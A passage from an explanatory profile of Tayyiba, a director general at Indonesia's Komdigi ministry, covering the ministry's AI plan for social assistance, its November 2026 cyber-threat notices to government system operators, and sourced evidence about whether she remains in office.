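Meutya said the ministry was preparing to use AI to distribute social assistance to 50 million people, after a trial in Banyuwangi, East Java, according to VOI's *Komdigi Prepares AI to Distribute Social Assistance to 50 Million People*. She thought it could become one of the world's largest programmes for bringing people into digital finance. The performance report for 2025 also includes a limited trial of digital social assistance. These are the minister's plans, but Tayyiba's own recorded comment on AI as director general is the brief one about the Ministry of Health.

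### The security notices of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Tayyiba's directorate general sent three letters warning of possible cyberattacks on government websites and services. BSSN had issued a security advisory the day before. The threat, still unverified when the letters went out, had circulated on social media as a protest against a system for taxing foreign digital transactions, according to Harian Jogja's *Ancaman Siber Sasar Layanan Pemerintah, Kemkomdigi Tingkatkan Pengamanan* (2026).

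One letter went to users of PDN-1 and the government cloud, and another to the officials who manage government domain names. Winduajie (2026), in *Komdigi Terbitkan Surat Imbauan Waspada Ancaman Siber, Minta Instansi Pemerintah Perketat Keamanan*, reports that the third went to all public-sector operators of electronic systems, whereas Harian Jogja reports that it went to private-sector ones. Winduajie is probably right, since the threat was to government services and the other letters went to people who run or use them.

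The recipients of the letters were asked to strengthen their protection, watch their networks more closely, look for weaknesses and prepare for an incident. The ministry was also expanding its use of deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its origin and destination.

Aries Kusdaryono, the branch's director of strategy and policy, presented the measures on 10 November. He said that agencies could not ignore the risk and that the priority was to keep government services secure and running. The letters came from Tayyiba's branch, but there is no evidence that she wrote them or decided to send them.

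### Her current status

Tayyiba probably still holds the post in December 2026, but the last confirmation by name is from March. A copy of Komdigi's public-information site from that month includes an undated list of senior officials, with Tayyiba as director general and Ismail as secretary-general. The list is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since official pages can be outdated or wrong, as her own profile seems to be.

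The ministry's later documents don't settle the matter, because the domain-name procedure of June 2026 and the August letter refer to the director general only by title. The ministry also made two rounds of appointments in 2026, but the known appointees ranked below director general. Those appointed on 13 March included several directors and the secretary of another directorate general, according to VOI's *Kemkomdigi Officials Asked to Accelerate Digital Transformation*. The five in Liputan6's *Komdigi Lantik 5 Pejabat Baru untuk Perkuat AI dan Layanan Digital* (2026), published on 30 July, were in the tier below the directors general.
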